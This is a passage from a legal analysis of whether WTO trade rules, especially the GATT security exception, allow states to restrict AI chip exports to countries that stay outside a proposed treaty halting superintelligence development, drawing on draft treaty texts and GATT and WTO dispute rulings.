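# WTO security exceptions and the legality of conditioning chip trade on treaty membership

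## The proposed chip condition and the trade rules it meets

Several proposals for an international halt to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task, depend on controlling the chips used to train AI systems. Only states that accepted the halt could keep buying those chips. Most states that might not join belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements restrict export bans and discrimination between members. This raises the question of whether one WTO member may block AI chip exports to another for not joining the halt.

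No such treaty is in force, and no WTO tribunal has ruled on a condition like this. Any assessment of its legality therefore has to rely on the wording of the proposals and on how tribunals have interpreted WTO rules in disputes over steel, beef and railway transit.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The fullest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary. Under the draft, a coalition of states led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) and open runs above 10²² to inspectors. To make compliance checkable, members would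 put every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, into declared, monitored sites. A Coalition Technical Body would run the scheme, and an Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, could veto its decisions.

Article VI bars any party from selling or transferring AI chips, or the equipment for making them, unless the Technical Body authorises and tracks the transaction. The chance of authorisation depends on the goods and on where the buyer is.

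| Goods | Buyer in a party state | Buyer outside |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption; the Executive Council must agree by consensus | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for them | No restriction under this article | Authorisation required; no presumption either way |

In export licensing, a "presumption of denial" means that officials refuse a license unless the applicant gives a sufficient reason to grant it. Article VI doesn't list which reasons would be sufficient. Equipment gets stricter treatment than chips, even among parties, because chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, while a factory keeps producing new ones. Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

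The provision in the table's bottom row would affect ordinary trade the most. The draft defines an "advanced" chip as one made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. That generation dates from about 2011, so the rule covers the processors in everyday phones and laptops. A non-member with no interest in AI would still need the coalition's permission to import these chips. Article VI does not specify whether transferring a finished phone counts as transferring the chip inside it.

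A refusal on these terms would be hard to get around. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. China has a domestic supply chain but would be inside the coalition.

Article I justifies these restrictions on non-parties as being "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". The drafters believe a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and nobody can check what happens on chips in a country that admits no inspectors. Scher and colleagues add a different reason in their commentary on Article VI, where they describe the ability to make and own chips undisturbed as "a positive incentive to join the agreement". They make the same point about the use of chips in their notes to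 Article VII.

Much of the legal analysis depends on this double purpose, because the two reasons call for different rules. If only safety mattered, the test would be whether someone can verify what the chips are doing, and a non-member that let inspectors in should get its chips. If the aim is to bring states into the treaty, members have to refuse chips even to that non-member, which would otherwise have less reason to sign. WTO law excuses some restrictions that protect life or security, but recruiting members for a treaty is not among the purposes it lists.

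A defender of the draft could reasonably reply that recruitment may itself be a safety measure, because joining brings duties that chip monitoring does not. Article VIII, for example, also requires parties to ban research into much more efficient training methods, because such methods could one day make small, unmonitored clusters dangerous. On this view, a country outside the treaty could still undermine the halt even if its chips were inspected. It is uncertain whether a panel would accept this argument. Negotiators could improve their chances by leaving the language of incentives out of the final commentary, but they could not so easily hide that the draft makes chip trade depend on whether a country has signed.

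Taiwan does not fit that design easily. It produces most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes it an awkward signatory to a treaty that China helps to lead. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare its adherence to the agreement's principles and accept inspections without becoming a party. Taiwan already has a similar arrangement for nuclear material with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues therefore foresee a non-party that keeps its chips because it accepts monitoring, and any other non-party could ask why it can't have the same terms.

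### Two earlier proposals

Earlier schemes tied access to chips to how a state regulates AI, without requiring a halt. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article III of that treaty restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Similarly, a new International AI Agency would set safeguards for the largest training runs, and participating states would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that comply with them. A country that failed could come into compliance and apply again.

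That sounds like a test of conduct. In the last phase of Belfield's plan, however, participating states would withhold chips from any state that does not take part in the agency, so the proposal demands membership as well as safeguards. The proposal covers far fewer goods than the 2025 draft. Belfield and co-authors estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of all chips finer than 7 nanometres and about 0.00026 per cent of all chips. Belfield would build the agreement on the export controls that the United States began in October 2022, and writes that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia "could chafe" at the limits. Both are WTO members and could bring a complaint there.

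The idea of sorting whole countries in this way goes back at least to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposed an organisation that would certify states, not companies, for the quality of their AI regulation, much as international bodies audit states on aviation safety. Certified states would bar imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also withhold specialised chips from those states. In the stronger version, a state must impose these restrictions on others to be certified itself. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of losing access to AI markets gives states a reason to join and stay in compliance.

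### How a refusal would come before the WTO

The WTO opened in 1995 and has more than 160 members, including the United States, China and every other government that controls a major step in chip production. Members need not be states. Taiwan belongs as a separate customs territory, and the European Union belongs alongside its own member countries. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that governments carried over into the WTO's founding agreements, covers trade in goods, including chips and the machines that make them. Renting time on a chip in someone else's data centre is a service, which falls under a separate agreement. The distinction has some practical importance because the 2025 draft would let outsiders keep renting monitored chips inside party states, though its commentary notes that the coalition might cut off this access too.

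Two GATT rules apply most directly to a refusal to sell. Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule, requires a member to extend any advantage it gives one country's trade to the trade of all WTO members. Article XI forbids most bans and restrictive licences on exports. Two sets of exceptions can excuse a breach of these rules. The general exceptions in Article XX permit measures for listed public purposes, such as protecting human life, if the member applies them without unjustifiable discrimination. The security exception in Article XXI permits measures for listed security reasons.

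Only governments can bring a WTO complaint, and only against the acts of other governments. If Nvidia turned down an order for commercial reasons, no GATT rule would apply. The coalition and its Technical Body would not be WTO members, so no one could bring a case against them either. A country outside the treaty would have to bring its case against a WTO member whose authorities blocked the shipment. That might be Taiwan for chips leaving a factory there, or the United States for chips under American licensing rules.

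The outsider would first ask that member for consultations. If these did not settle the dispute within 60 days, the outsider could ask the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all WTO members sit, to set up a panel, normally of three people, to give the first ruling. The respondent can block the request at one meeting. At the next, the body sets up the panel unless every member present, including the complainant, agrees not to, so the respondent can't block it alone a second time.

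A panel usually looks for a breach before it considers exceptions. The complainant must show that the measure exists and breaks an obligation; otherwise it loses, and no exception is needed. If the complainant succeeds, the respondent must show that the measure meets the terms of an exception. The WTO's Appellate Body set out this burden of proof in 1997, in a dispute between India and the United States over wool shirts, when it held that whoever asserts a claim or a defence must prove it.

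The outsider has to prove that the exporter denies it chips that other countries can buy. A published rule like Article VI of the draft, once a member applied it, would supply most of that proof. The outsider need not prove that its data centres are harmless or that the halt is a bad idea. The exporter has the harder task of justifying the denial. If it relies on the security exception, how much it must show is disputed, because part of that text refers to what the state invoking it "considers necessary".

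In a legal appendix, Trager and colleagues turn almost immediately to the exceptions. They call export controls on AI inputs compatible with trade law "prima facie", citing both the general exceptions and the security exception, but add that the controls may have to pass a necessity test. A panel would weigh the importance of the interest at stake, how much the measure contributes to that interest and how severely the measure restricts trade. It would also ask whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect the controls to pass if they reduce the risks from AI, partly because the controls would follow internationally agreed standards.

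This is a plausible first reading for a certificate open to any state that regulates well, but it gives less support to a rule that depends on treaty membership. A standard that the refused buyer has declined to join is "internationally agreed" only among the other states, and monitoring without membership is an obvious candidate for the less restrictive alternative. The appendix also quotes the security exception but does not discuss the panel rulings already issued on it by 2023.

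A treaty creates rights and duties only for states that consent to it, so states outside the WTO, such as Iran and North Korea, cannot invoke the promises WTO members made to one another. An exporting country could refuse them chips on any ground without answering to a WTO panel. The same principle protects WTO members that don't join a halt treaty, because the treaty's parties cannot cancel their WTO obligations to those members by agreeing among themselves.

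### Country Z's order and three grounds for refusing it

Suppose a WTO member, Country Z, has not joined the halt treaty. It has no frontier AI programme, so nobody there trains models near the limit of what is possible. A company in Country Z orders 10,000 AI chips for civilian work: hospital software, weather forecasts and a translation service that runs on existing models. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 a chip. At that price, the order is worth about $312 million.

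The chips could be dangerous despite their civilian purpose. On the assumptions in the draft's commentary, 16 H100s would need two years of continuous work to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand H100s would need about 28 hours if the work divided evenly. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre of roughly this size, but finding it would not show them what the chips were running. It is therefore not absurd for an exporter to worry about Country Z's order, even if it believes everything on the order form.

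It could refuse the order under any of three conditions.

Under a military-use condition, the exporter refuses chips only where they would supply a military. AI chips are dual-use (civilian and military), so the exporter must assess the buyer and the risk that the chips will reach a military. On the facts given, the exporter would fill Country Z's order. The condition does not restrict a civilian company that trains a dangerous model.

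Under a safeguards condition, the exporter refuses to export chips to Country Z unless it accepts monitoring of how they are used, whether or not it joins the treaty. The monitoring could use the methods that Article VII of the draft lists for parties, such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. Here Country Z controls the outcome. Belfield's agreement comes closest to this model, and the suggested arrangement for Taiwan also follows it.

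Under a membership condition, the exporter refuses because Country Z has not joined, regardless of the hospital software or any offer to admit inspectors. Article VI of the draft sets this rule. Its only qualification is that a presumption might be overcome, and the draft does not explain how. Country Z might have legitimate reasons for staying out even if it does not want to build superintelligence. A party must accept the research bans as well as the chip monitoring, and it must open a suspected site within 24 hours when the Executive Council calls for an inspection. Under Article XIV, it also accepts amendments that take effect once the Executive Council agrees on them, which at first requires agreement between the United States and China.

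## Which trade obligations a membership condition breaks

Country Z could base its complaint on Articles I and XI of the GATT, and also on Article XIII, a second rule against discrimination. A single breach is enough to move the dispute on to the exceptions, but Country Z would plead all three articles so that the exporter would have to justify the discrimination as well as the restriction.

### Export licences that officials may refuse

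Article XI:1 bars "prohibitions or restrictions other than duties, taxes or other charges" on exports to another member, including those that operate through "export licences or other measures". A simple ban on chip exports to Country Z is clearly a prohibition. The 2025 draft would instead have officials consider each order under a presumption of denial, so a defender could argue that Country Z faces a procedure rather than a ban.

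A GATT panel considered a similar defence in a dispute that also concerned chips. In September 1986 Japan settled a quarrel with the United States, whose chipmakers had accused Japanese firms of selling memory chips below cost. Japan agreed to monitor its exporters' costs and prices on sales to third countries as well as to the United States, and the European Economic Community objected that this raised prices for European buyers. The panel's report, *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (GATT, 1988), describes a system that relied largely on "administrative guidance", or informal official pressure on companies. The trade ministry, MITI, repeatedly asked producers not to export below cost, and it issued quarterly demand forecasts and expected them to adjust their output accordingly. Exporters who failed to report their prices risked up to six months' penal servitude. In January 1987 MITI also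 cut the value above which a shipment needed a licence from 1 million yen to 50,000 yen, and applications almost doubled.

Japan argued that Article XI:1 did not apply because its requests were not legally binding, it had never refused a licence over price, and companies were limiting exports in their own interest. The panel disagreed, noting that the article refers to "measures", not laws. It found that companies had enough reason to comply and that the restriction depended essentially on government action, so it concluded that the system differed from formal export control only in form.

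The panel found a second breach in the licensing delays, which had reached three months. An earlier GATT ruling had accepted an import licence issued on the fifth working day as automatic and therefore not a restriction, but a three-month wait was clearly not automatic. Japan then changed its system. *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989) reports that its ambassador told the GATT Council in March 1989 that Japan would collect price information only after export.

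If a three-month delay restricts exports, a presumption of denial certainly does. Under the ruling, Article XI also covers informal requests. If a government published no rule and just asked Nvidia or TSMC not to sell to outsiders, Country Z could challenge the request itself, provided the company had strong reasons to comply and would otherwise have made the sale.

WTO panels have since stated the point about licences more broadly. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, describes a 1999 dispute over Indian import licences, in which the panel held that any discretionary or non-automatic licensing system is a restriction by its nature. Argentina also lost a case over its import approval system, partly because it was unclear how its agencies would use their discretion. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, upheld that result in January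 2015, according to Japan's trade ministry, METI. Article VI of the draft has the same weakness. The drafters could fix it by publishing criteria for overcoming the presumption, but the licence would still not be automatic.

Country Z could also bring a complaint before any refusal. As Jaffe explains, a complainant can challenge a rule "as such" if it requires officials to break an obligation, and a standing presumption of denial might count as such a rule even if officials could in theory depart from it. Country Z would not have to show lost sales, because WTO rules presume that a breach harms the complainant.

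Because Article XI exempts "duties, taxes or other charges", an exporting government could tax chip exports, even at a prohibitive rate, without breaching it. But Article I covers charges on exports, so the government would have to impose the same tax on chips bound for treaty parties. A uniform tax would give no state a reason to join. China would have even less room to use export taxes because, as Jaffe notes, it has committed itself to eliminating them.

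### Advantages that must go to every member

Article I:1 applies to "all rules and formalities in connection with" importation and exportation. Any advantage a member grants to a product destined for one country must go "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product destined for every other WTO member. The draft gives AI chips bound for a party state a presumption of approval, which is an advantage in export formalities. An H100 for Country Z is physically identical to an H100 for a party. The dispute would therefore be about the word "unconditionally", because the coalition would argue that it offers every state the same advantage on the same condition.

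Belgium made a comparable offer to its trading partners. It charged a 7.5 per cent levy on foreign goods bought by its public bodies, unless the goods came from a country whose employers paid into a family allowance scheme that met Belgian requirements. The levy was meant to offset what Belgium's own scheme cost domestic producers. Belgium exempted goods from Luxembourg, the Netherlands, France, Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom, but not from Denmark or Norway. In a complaint that GATT circulated, Norway argued that its employers carried burdens as heavy as those of Belgian employers.

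In GATT's *Report on Belgian Family Allowances* (1952), the panel held that Belgium had to extend the exemption from its levy unconditionally to all GATT members, and that whether a country's allowances met the Belgian requirements "would be irrelevant". On this reading, the treaty's parties may not make Country Z's access to chips depend on its AI rules, so Country Z need not show that those rules are as good as the treaty's.

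The ruling has weaknesses as a precedent. The panel thought GATT's members would find it hard to reach "a very definite ruling", and it recommended only that Belgium hurry to remove the discrimination. Charnovitz (2005), in *Belgian Family Allowances and the challenge of origin-based discrimination*, asks whether the panel understood "unconditionally" as trade lawyers had used the word before 1947. But he concludes that Belgium would still lose under current WTO law.

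When the case was decided, GATT applied only provisionally, and governments could keep older laws that left their officials no choice. Belgium's law looked mandatory, but officials had already exempted a country whose scheme did not meet its requirements, so the panel was not persuaded that the law qualified. A coalition that supplied Taiwan outside the treaty, as Scher and colleagues suggest, would have similar trouble claiming that its rules left it no choice. Taiwan's terms would also be an advantage that Country Z could claim under Article I.

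### Whether treaty membership is a neutral condition

Taken literally, "unconditionally" might rule out every condition that has nothing to do with the product. Japan argued this in a case against Canada, which let certain carmakers import vehicles free of its usual 6.1 per cent duty under a scheme that grew out of a 1965 pact with the United States. To qualify, a manufacturer generally needed to have produced cars in Canada in 1963–64 and had to meet local production targets. Canada had closed the list of eligible companies in 1989. Canada replied that Article I forbids only conditions about where the goods come from, and that its own conditions were "origin-neutral" because an eligible company could import duty-free from anywhere.

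In *Canada – Autos* (2000), the WTO panel accepted neither side's reading of "unconditionally" in Article I. It held that a member may attach conditions to an advantage, even conditions unrelated to the product, but may not make the advantage depend on "the situation or conduct of those countries" whose trade is in question. It then found that Canada's scheme discriminated in practice. Carmakers import almost only their own makes, and the companies eligible for the exemption on cars were the Canadian subsidiaries of General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and Volvo, so the exemption favoured the countries where those groups had factories. The Appellate Body upheld the breach and confirmed that Article I covers discrimination in fact as well as in wording. It did not rule on the panel's reading of "unconditionally" because Canada had not appealed it.

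Treaty membership fails this test because whether a government has signed and ratified a treaty is plainly part of that country's situation or conduct. This is so even though the halt treaty is open to all states and names no country as an outsider. Belgium's exemption was open in the same sense, since Norway could have rewritten its family allowances to suit Belgian law. The *Canada – Autos* panel also cited a legal opinion that the GATT secretariat gave when Hungary was joining. Hungary reserved some tariff reductions for trade under cooperation contracts, and the secretariat thought that requiring such a contract implied conditional most-favoured-nation treatment, which GATT did not appear to allow.

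A later ruling narrowed the obligation but does little to help the coalition. In a dispute over the European Union's restrictions on seal products, the Appellate Body held that Article I bars only those conditions that harm the competitive opportunities of like imported products from some member. *The Appellate Body ruling in Seals* (2014), a commentary, explains that the harm must come from the measure's design, structure and expected operation. A refusal to supply Country Z does severe harm, and does so by design. The Appellate Body also rejected the European Union's argument that there is no breach where the harm comes only from a legitimate regulatory distinction. An exporter therefore could not answer an Article I claim by saying that treaty members are safer buyers, and would have to make that argument under the exceptions.

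The exporter might still object that these were disputes over imports, where the rules protect a foreign producer's chance to compete. When the United States refuses to let Nvidia sell to Country Z, the producer is American and the injured party is a foreign customer, so the seals test is awkward to apply. But Article I also refers to products "destined for" other countries, and the Appellate Body in *Canada – Autos* described the article's purpose as preventing discrimination by destination as well as by origin.

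The other two conditions are harder to classify. A military-use condition depends on what the buyer will do with the chips, and if officials apply the same test to hospitals in Country Z and in a party state, it does not discriminate between countries. The exporting country could lose that defence if its officials presume military use by every buyer in certain countries, or if it supplies the armies of allies while refusing others.

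A safeguards condition of the kind Belfield proposed again depends on a country's conduct. The exporter would do better to put the condition on the buyer, so that a data centre in any country may have chips if it admits inspectors and installs the cameras. The *Canada – Autos* panel accepted that origin-neutral terms for companies can be lawful. But inspectors need the local government's permission to enter a country. If in practice only companies in treaty states could meet the condition, Country Z could cite the same ruling to argue that the condition discriminates in fact.

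Shivam Kumar's *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) describes US regulations of January 2025 that capped AI chip sales to most countries and doubled the cap for any government that signed an agreement to align its export controls with American standards. The United States withdrew them that May. A WTO member could have complained under Article I that the higher cap was an advantage reserved for governments that signed, though the security exception might have defeated the complaint. Kumar's claim that countries in this middle group have no international forum in which to contest their position therefore goes too far for WTO members.

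### What Article XIII adds

Article XIII repeats the rule against discrimination for quantitative restrictions, such as bans and quotas. A member may not restrict exports of a product to another member unless it has "similarly prohibited or restricted" exports of the like product to all third countries. If a member presumes approval for chip exports to party states and denial for chip exports to Country Z, its restrictions are not similar.

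With a safeguards condition, the exporter has a better reply. It could say that it treats every destination alike, because it ships chips only to places that accept monitoring, including the treaty's own members. Whether "similarly" means the same test or the same access is open to argument. With a membership condition, the exporter cannot give this reply, because Country Z could accept identical monitoring and still get no chips.

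A panel hearing Country Z's case might never rule on Article I. In the Japanese chip case, the GATT panel declined to do so after finding a breach of Article XI, reasoning that it no longer mattered whether Japan applied an unlawful measure in a discriminatory way. But the Article I question would matter a good deal if the exporter later justified the restriction, because it might then also have to justify exempting its treaty partners.

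### The argument that export controls breach nothing

No GATT or WTO tribunal has held that a security-based export control breaches Article I or Article XI. Jaffe, who examined both articles in connection with China's 2022 complaint against American chip controls, considers it an open question whether such controls breach them at all, before any exception is considered. If they don't, the exporting country wins without invoking an exception.

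History gives this view some support. The United States and its allies founded COCOM, a committee that coordinated their Cold War export controls, at about the same time as GATT, and for decades hardly anyone suggested that the two were incompatible. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States demanded export licences for some European destinations but not others, contrary to Articles I and XIII. The American delegation answered that Article I did not require uniform formalities for restrictions imposed for security reasons. GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. Much later, when the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, they did not invoke Article I. Jaffe takes this as a sign that governments don't see it as a way to challenge export controls.

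These episodes are weaker evidence than they appear. In 1949 the chairman framed the question to members in terms of the exceptions, and the delegates of Cuba and Pakistan argued that the security exception made it unnecessary to decide the Article I question. China's rare-earth quotas capped total exports without favouring any destination, so the complainants had no reason to cite Article I. Governments have also brought the kind of claim that these episodes are supposed to rule out. In 2019 South Korea accused Japan of breaching both Articles I and XI by tightening export licences for three products, though it withdrew the case in 2023 before any ruling.

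Jaffe suggests that the United States could read "export licences" in Article XI as covering only licences that share out a quota, and cites the Japanese chip case in support. The panel's report is evidence against this reading, because the panel applied Article XI to Japan's licences even though Japan had no quota and had introduced the licensing system to enforce COCOM controls. A security licence could therefore breach Article XI. However, the European Community did not ask the panel to examine the COCOM controls themselves, and the delays it challenged came from price monitoring. The case therefore leaves open how a panel would rule on a refusal made purely on security grounds.

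The WTO's own guidance is stronger evidence. Members must notify the WTO of all their quantitative restrictions and name the provision that justifies each one, and the security exception is one of the provisions they can name. According to Jaffe, this duty extends to restrictions adopted under other treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Requiring a justification implies that such a restriction is a breach unless a WTO provision excuses it. In *Canada – Autos*, the Appellate Body also listed the security exception among the exceptions to most-favoured-nation treatment, and that exception would serve little purpose if the rule never applied to security measures.

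An exporter could use one ruling, by a panel on Chinese raw materials. The panel said that a licence does not separately breach Article XI if it only carries out a restriction justified elsewhere in the agreement and officials do not have undefined discretion to refuse it. Jaffe thinks this might spare the United States a finding of initial breach. But the exporter would still have to show that the underlying restriction is justified, so it would be arguing about the security exception at an earlier stage of the case.

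The argument best suits a military-use condition, because governments have long practised and tolerated such controls. Under ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, consistent practice can help interpret a provision if it shows that the parties agree on its meaning. Governments have no comparable practice of refusing civilian goods to a friendly state for staying out of a treaty.

### Refusing cloud access instead of chips

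Suppose Country Z's company asks to rent the same 10,000 chips in a party state's data centre instead of buying them. If the coalition banned such rentals, which the draft at first allows, Country Z would have to rely on the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS).

Country Z would be in a much weaker position if the United States restricted cloud services rather than chip exports. GATS has no equivalent of GATT Article XI's ban on export restrictions. Its most-favoured-nation rule, Article II, also requires members to act "immediately and unconditionally", but it protects the services and service suppliers of other members. When the United States forbids an American cloud company to serve a company in Country Z, it restricts an American supplier, and the foreign customer has no obvious claim under the wording of Article II.

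Other GATS duties depend on each member's schedule of specific commitments. A member must open its market to foreign services, and treat them as well as its own, only in the sectors it has listed there and subject to any limits it wrote. Members can disagree about what a listing covers. In *Canada – Autos*, Canada told the WTO panel that it had made no commitment on wholesale trade in cars, because it had listed code 6111, the sale of motor vehicles, only under retailing. Japan replied that the code covers both wholesale and retail. Many schedules date from the 1990s, so a complainant would have to fit the rental of AI chips under an older heading such as data processing. Even then, the commitments mainly concern foreign suppliers entering the member's market, which is the reverse of Country Z's problem.

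Country Z might have a stronger claim if it presented its companies as suppliers. Its translation firm may sell to customers in party states, and without rented chips it would compete there on worse terms than rivals from those states. The exporter would answer, much as Canada did, that the measure does not affect the firm in its capacity as a service supplier. China's complaint offers little support for Country Z's approach, because the only GATS provision in Jaffe's list of its claims is Article VI, which concerns the fair administration of rules and the review of decisions.

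If a services claim succeeded, the exporter could invoke the security exception in GATS Article XIV *bis*, which closely follows the wording of GATT Article XXI. The United States cited both provisions in its reply to China.

The table rates the likelihood of a breach before any exception applies, with the confidence of each judgment.

| Obligation | Military-use condition | Safeguards condition | Membership condition |
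|---|---|---|---|
| GATT Article XI:1: no export restrictions | Likely, if officials review each sale; medium confidence | Very likely; high confidence | Very likely; high confidence |
| GATT Article I:1: advantages for all members | Unlikely, if every destination faces the same test; medium confidence | Likely, if the condition falls on the buyer's state; medium confidence | Very likely; high confidence |
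| GATT Article XIII: similar restrictions for all destinations | Unlikely, if every destination faces the same test; medium confidence | Uncertain; low confidence | Very likely; high confidence |
| GATS, if the refusal covers cloud access | Unlikely; medium confidence | Unlikely; medium confidence | Unlikely, unless outsiders' firms can claim as suppliers; low confidence |

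## The security exception and the Russia transit ruling

Once Country Z had proved a breach, the exporter would probably first invoke the security exception in Article XXI, which gives the government invoking it more discretion than the general exceptions do. Governments disagreed for seventy years about how much more discretion it gives. No WTO panel interpreted the article until *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (WTO, 2019), a ruling on Ukraine's complaint about road and rail routes across Russia.

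### What Article XXI permits

The article has three paragraphs. Under paragraph (a), a member need not supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) leaves members free to carry out their obligations under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace. Most disputes concern paragraph (b), which preserves a member's right to any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided that the action falls under one of three headings:

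- (i) action relating to fissionable materials, such as uranium, or their source materials;
- (ii) action relating to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment;
- (iii) action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

AI chips are not fissionable, so heading (i) does not cover them. Heading (ii) might cover chips bound for an army, and paragraph (c) would apply only if the exporter were acting under an obligation in the UN Charter. The exporter would therefore depend mainly on heading (iii) to refuse chips for Country Z's hospitals and weather forecasts.

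Article XXI lacks the proviso against arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination that opens the general exceptions in Article XX. This helps the exporter, because a membership condition discriminates between countries by design.

It is unclear how much the words "which it considers" leave to the member's judgment. On a narrow reading, the member decides only whether its action is necessary. On a broader reading, it also decides what its essential security interests are. On the broadest reading, the words also apply to the three headings, so the member even decides whether an emergency exists. The exception would then be entirely self-judging, with nothing left for a panel to review.

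### The drafting of 1946 and 1947

Governments negotiated GATT alongside a charter for an International Trade Organization (ITO), which never came into being. Article XXI follows the draft charter almost word for word. *Trade Multilateralism and U.S. National Security* (Pinchis-Paulsen, 2019), a study of the American archives, describes the United States as the main architect of the exception's design and placement.

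The first American draft of the charter, from September 1946, put security in the same list as ordinary exceptions. The New York draft of early 1947 placed the whole list under the proviso against unjustifiable discrimination. Neither draft contained the words "which it considers". In May 1947 the United States proposed moving the security items to the end of the charter, where they would apply to the whole charter and would not be subject to the proviso. On 4 July the United States added a phrase about action that a member "may consider to be necessary".

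The American delegation had argued over that phrase. The WTO panel later reconstructed the argument from the legal scholar Kenneth Vandevelde's study of the delegation's minutes. The War Department's representative wanted every ITO member to be able to interpret the exception for itself, outside the charter's dispute procedure. Other delegates feared that some countries would abuse this power and wreck the charter. One said it "would be far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to let governments escape their obligations on the pretext of national security. The delegation voted against unilateral interpretation.

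The vote also settled a point of wording. One version would have covered action that a member considers "to be necessary and to relate to" arms or an emergency, which would have let the member judge both whether the action was necessary and whether it related to those subjects. The delegation preferred a version that let the member judge only necessity.

The other governments discussed the exception in Geneva on 24 July. The Dutch delegate worried that it might be "a very big loophole in the whole Charter". He pointed out that several peace treaties were still unsigned, so a government might declare an emergency and build up its farming behind trade barriers to secure its food supply. The American delegate replied that an exception for anything relating to security "would permit anything under the sun", and that the emergency heading was limited "primarily in the time". He had in mind the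 two years before the United States entered the Second World War, when it already had rigid controls on imports and exports. He also warned of countries adopting commercial measures "under the guise of security".

The negotiators feared abuse and tried to limit it by listing the circumstances in which a member could use the exception. They were less clear about who would enforce the list. When the Australian delegate asked whether the article's new position put it beyond the disputes procedure, the American delegate said it did not, and Australia dropped its reservation. But the chairman thought the "atmosphere inside the ITO" would be the only efficient guarantee against abuse. Later that month, a subcommittee deleted a clause that would have let the International Court of Justice hear disputes about the security headings.

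### The routes Russia closed

Relations between Ukraine and Russia collapsed after Ukraine's change of government in February 2014. Russia annexed Crimea, fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine, and several countries imposed sanctions on Russia. That August, Russia banned many foods and farm products from those countries. Ukraine had meanwhile decided to seek economic integration with the European Union instead of joining Russia's Eurasian Economic Union.

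Ukrainian exporters sent goods to Central Asia by road and rail across Russia. Russia restricted this traffic in several steps. In November 2014 it stopped foods and farm products on its ban list from crossing its border with Belarus on their way from Ukraine to other countries, and sent them through designated checkpoints instead. From 1 January 2016 all Ukrainian cargo for Kazakhstan had to detour through Belarus, with identification seals and registration cards. On 1 July 2016 Russia extended this rule to cargo for the Kyrgyz Republic and closed even the detour to goods on the ban list and to any goods subject to import duty in the Eurasian Economic Union. The Kazakh or Kyrgyz government could ask for a derogation, but Ukraine said Russia had never granted one.

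Ukraine requested consultations in September 2016. It claimed that Russia had violated GATT Article V, which guarantees freedom of transit, Article X, which covers the publication and administration of trade rules, and commitments Russia had made on joining the WTO. Russia invoked Article XXI(b)(iii) and argued that the panel therefore had no authority to examine the matter further. It did not contest Ukraine's claims on their merits.

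Russia would say little about what the emergency was. In its first submission, it mentioned only an emergency that occurred in 2014. At the second hearing, it asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about whether it would be an emergency if a neighbouring country suffered unrest near the border, lost control of that border, sent refugees across it and imposed sanctions without United Nations approval. When the panel asked how close this was to the facts, Russia's representative pointed to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's reports to the WTO, in which Ukraine blamed its economic troubles on the annexation of Crimea and "the military conflict in the east".

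### The case for leaving the judgment to members

Russia argued that a member alone determines its essential security interests and what it must do to protect them. It said the WTO was in no position to decide whether an emergency existed, and that any review would interfere in the affairs of a sovereign state. It asked the panel to record only that Russia had invoked the exception.

The United States, a third party in the case, agreed with Russia about the law. In a letter to the panel's chairman, the Office of the US Trade Representative called national security a political matter that WTO dispute settlement could not resolve (USTR 2017). It accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but considered the issue "non-justiciable", meaning that no legal standard existed for deciding it.

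The United States began with the grammar of the phrase "which it considers" in Article XXI. USTR's *Third-Party Oral Statement of the United States of America* (2018) argued that "it" refers to the member and that to "consider" something is to believe it, so the test is the member's own belief. Several of the general exceptions use the word "necessary" without "which it considers". WTO members explicitly provided for outside review in Article 26 of the WTO's rules on disputes, which covers certain cases in which a party "considers and a panel or the Appellate Body determines that" a condition is met. Article XXI does not mention a determination by anyone other than the member. USTR's *Responses of the United States of America to Questions From the Panel* (2018) added that heading (iii) completes the sentence that "which it considers" begins, so the member also judges whether there is an emergency.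 Canada had made the same grammatical point.

The United States also relied on past practice. It cited the 1949 vote against Czechoslovakia, which had complained about US controls that somewhat resembled a membership condition. The United States licensed scarce or militarily significant goods for countries in the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for Europe, and restricted them for Eastern European countries outside it. In 1982, during the Falklands conflict, the European Communities, Canada and Australia suspended imports from Argentina. The European representative told GATT that such measures "required neither notification, justification nor approval".

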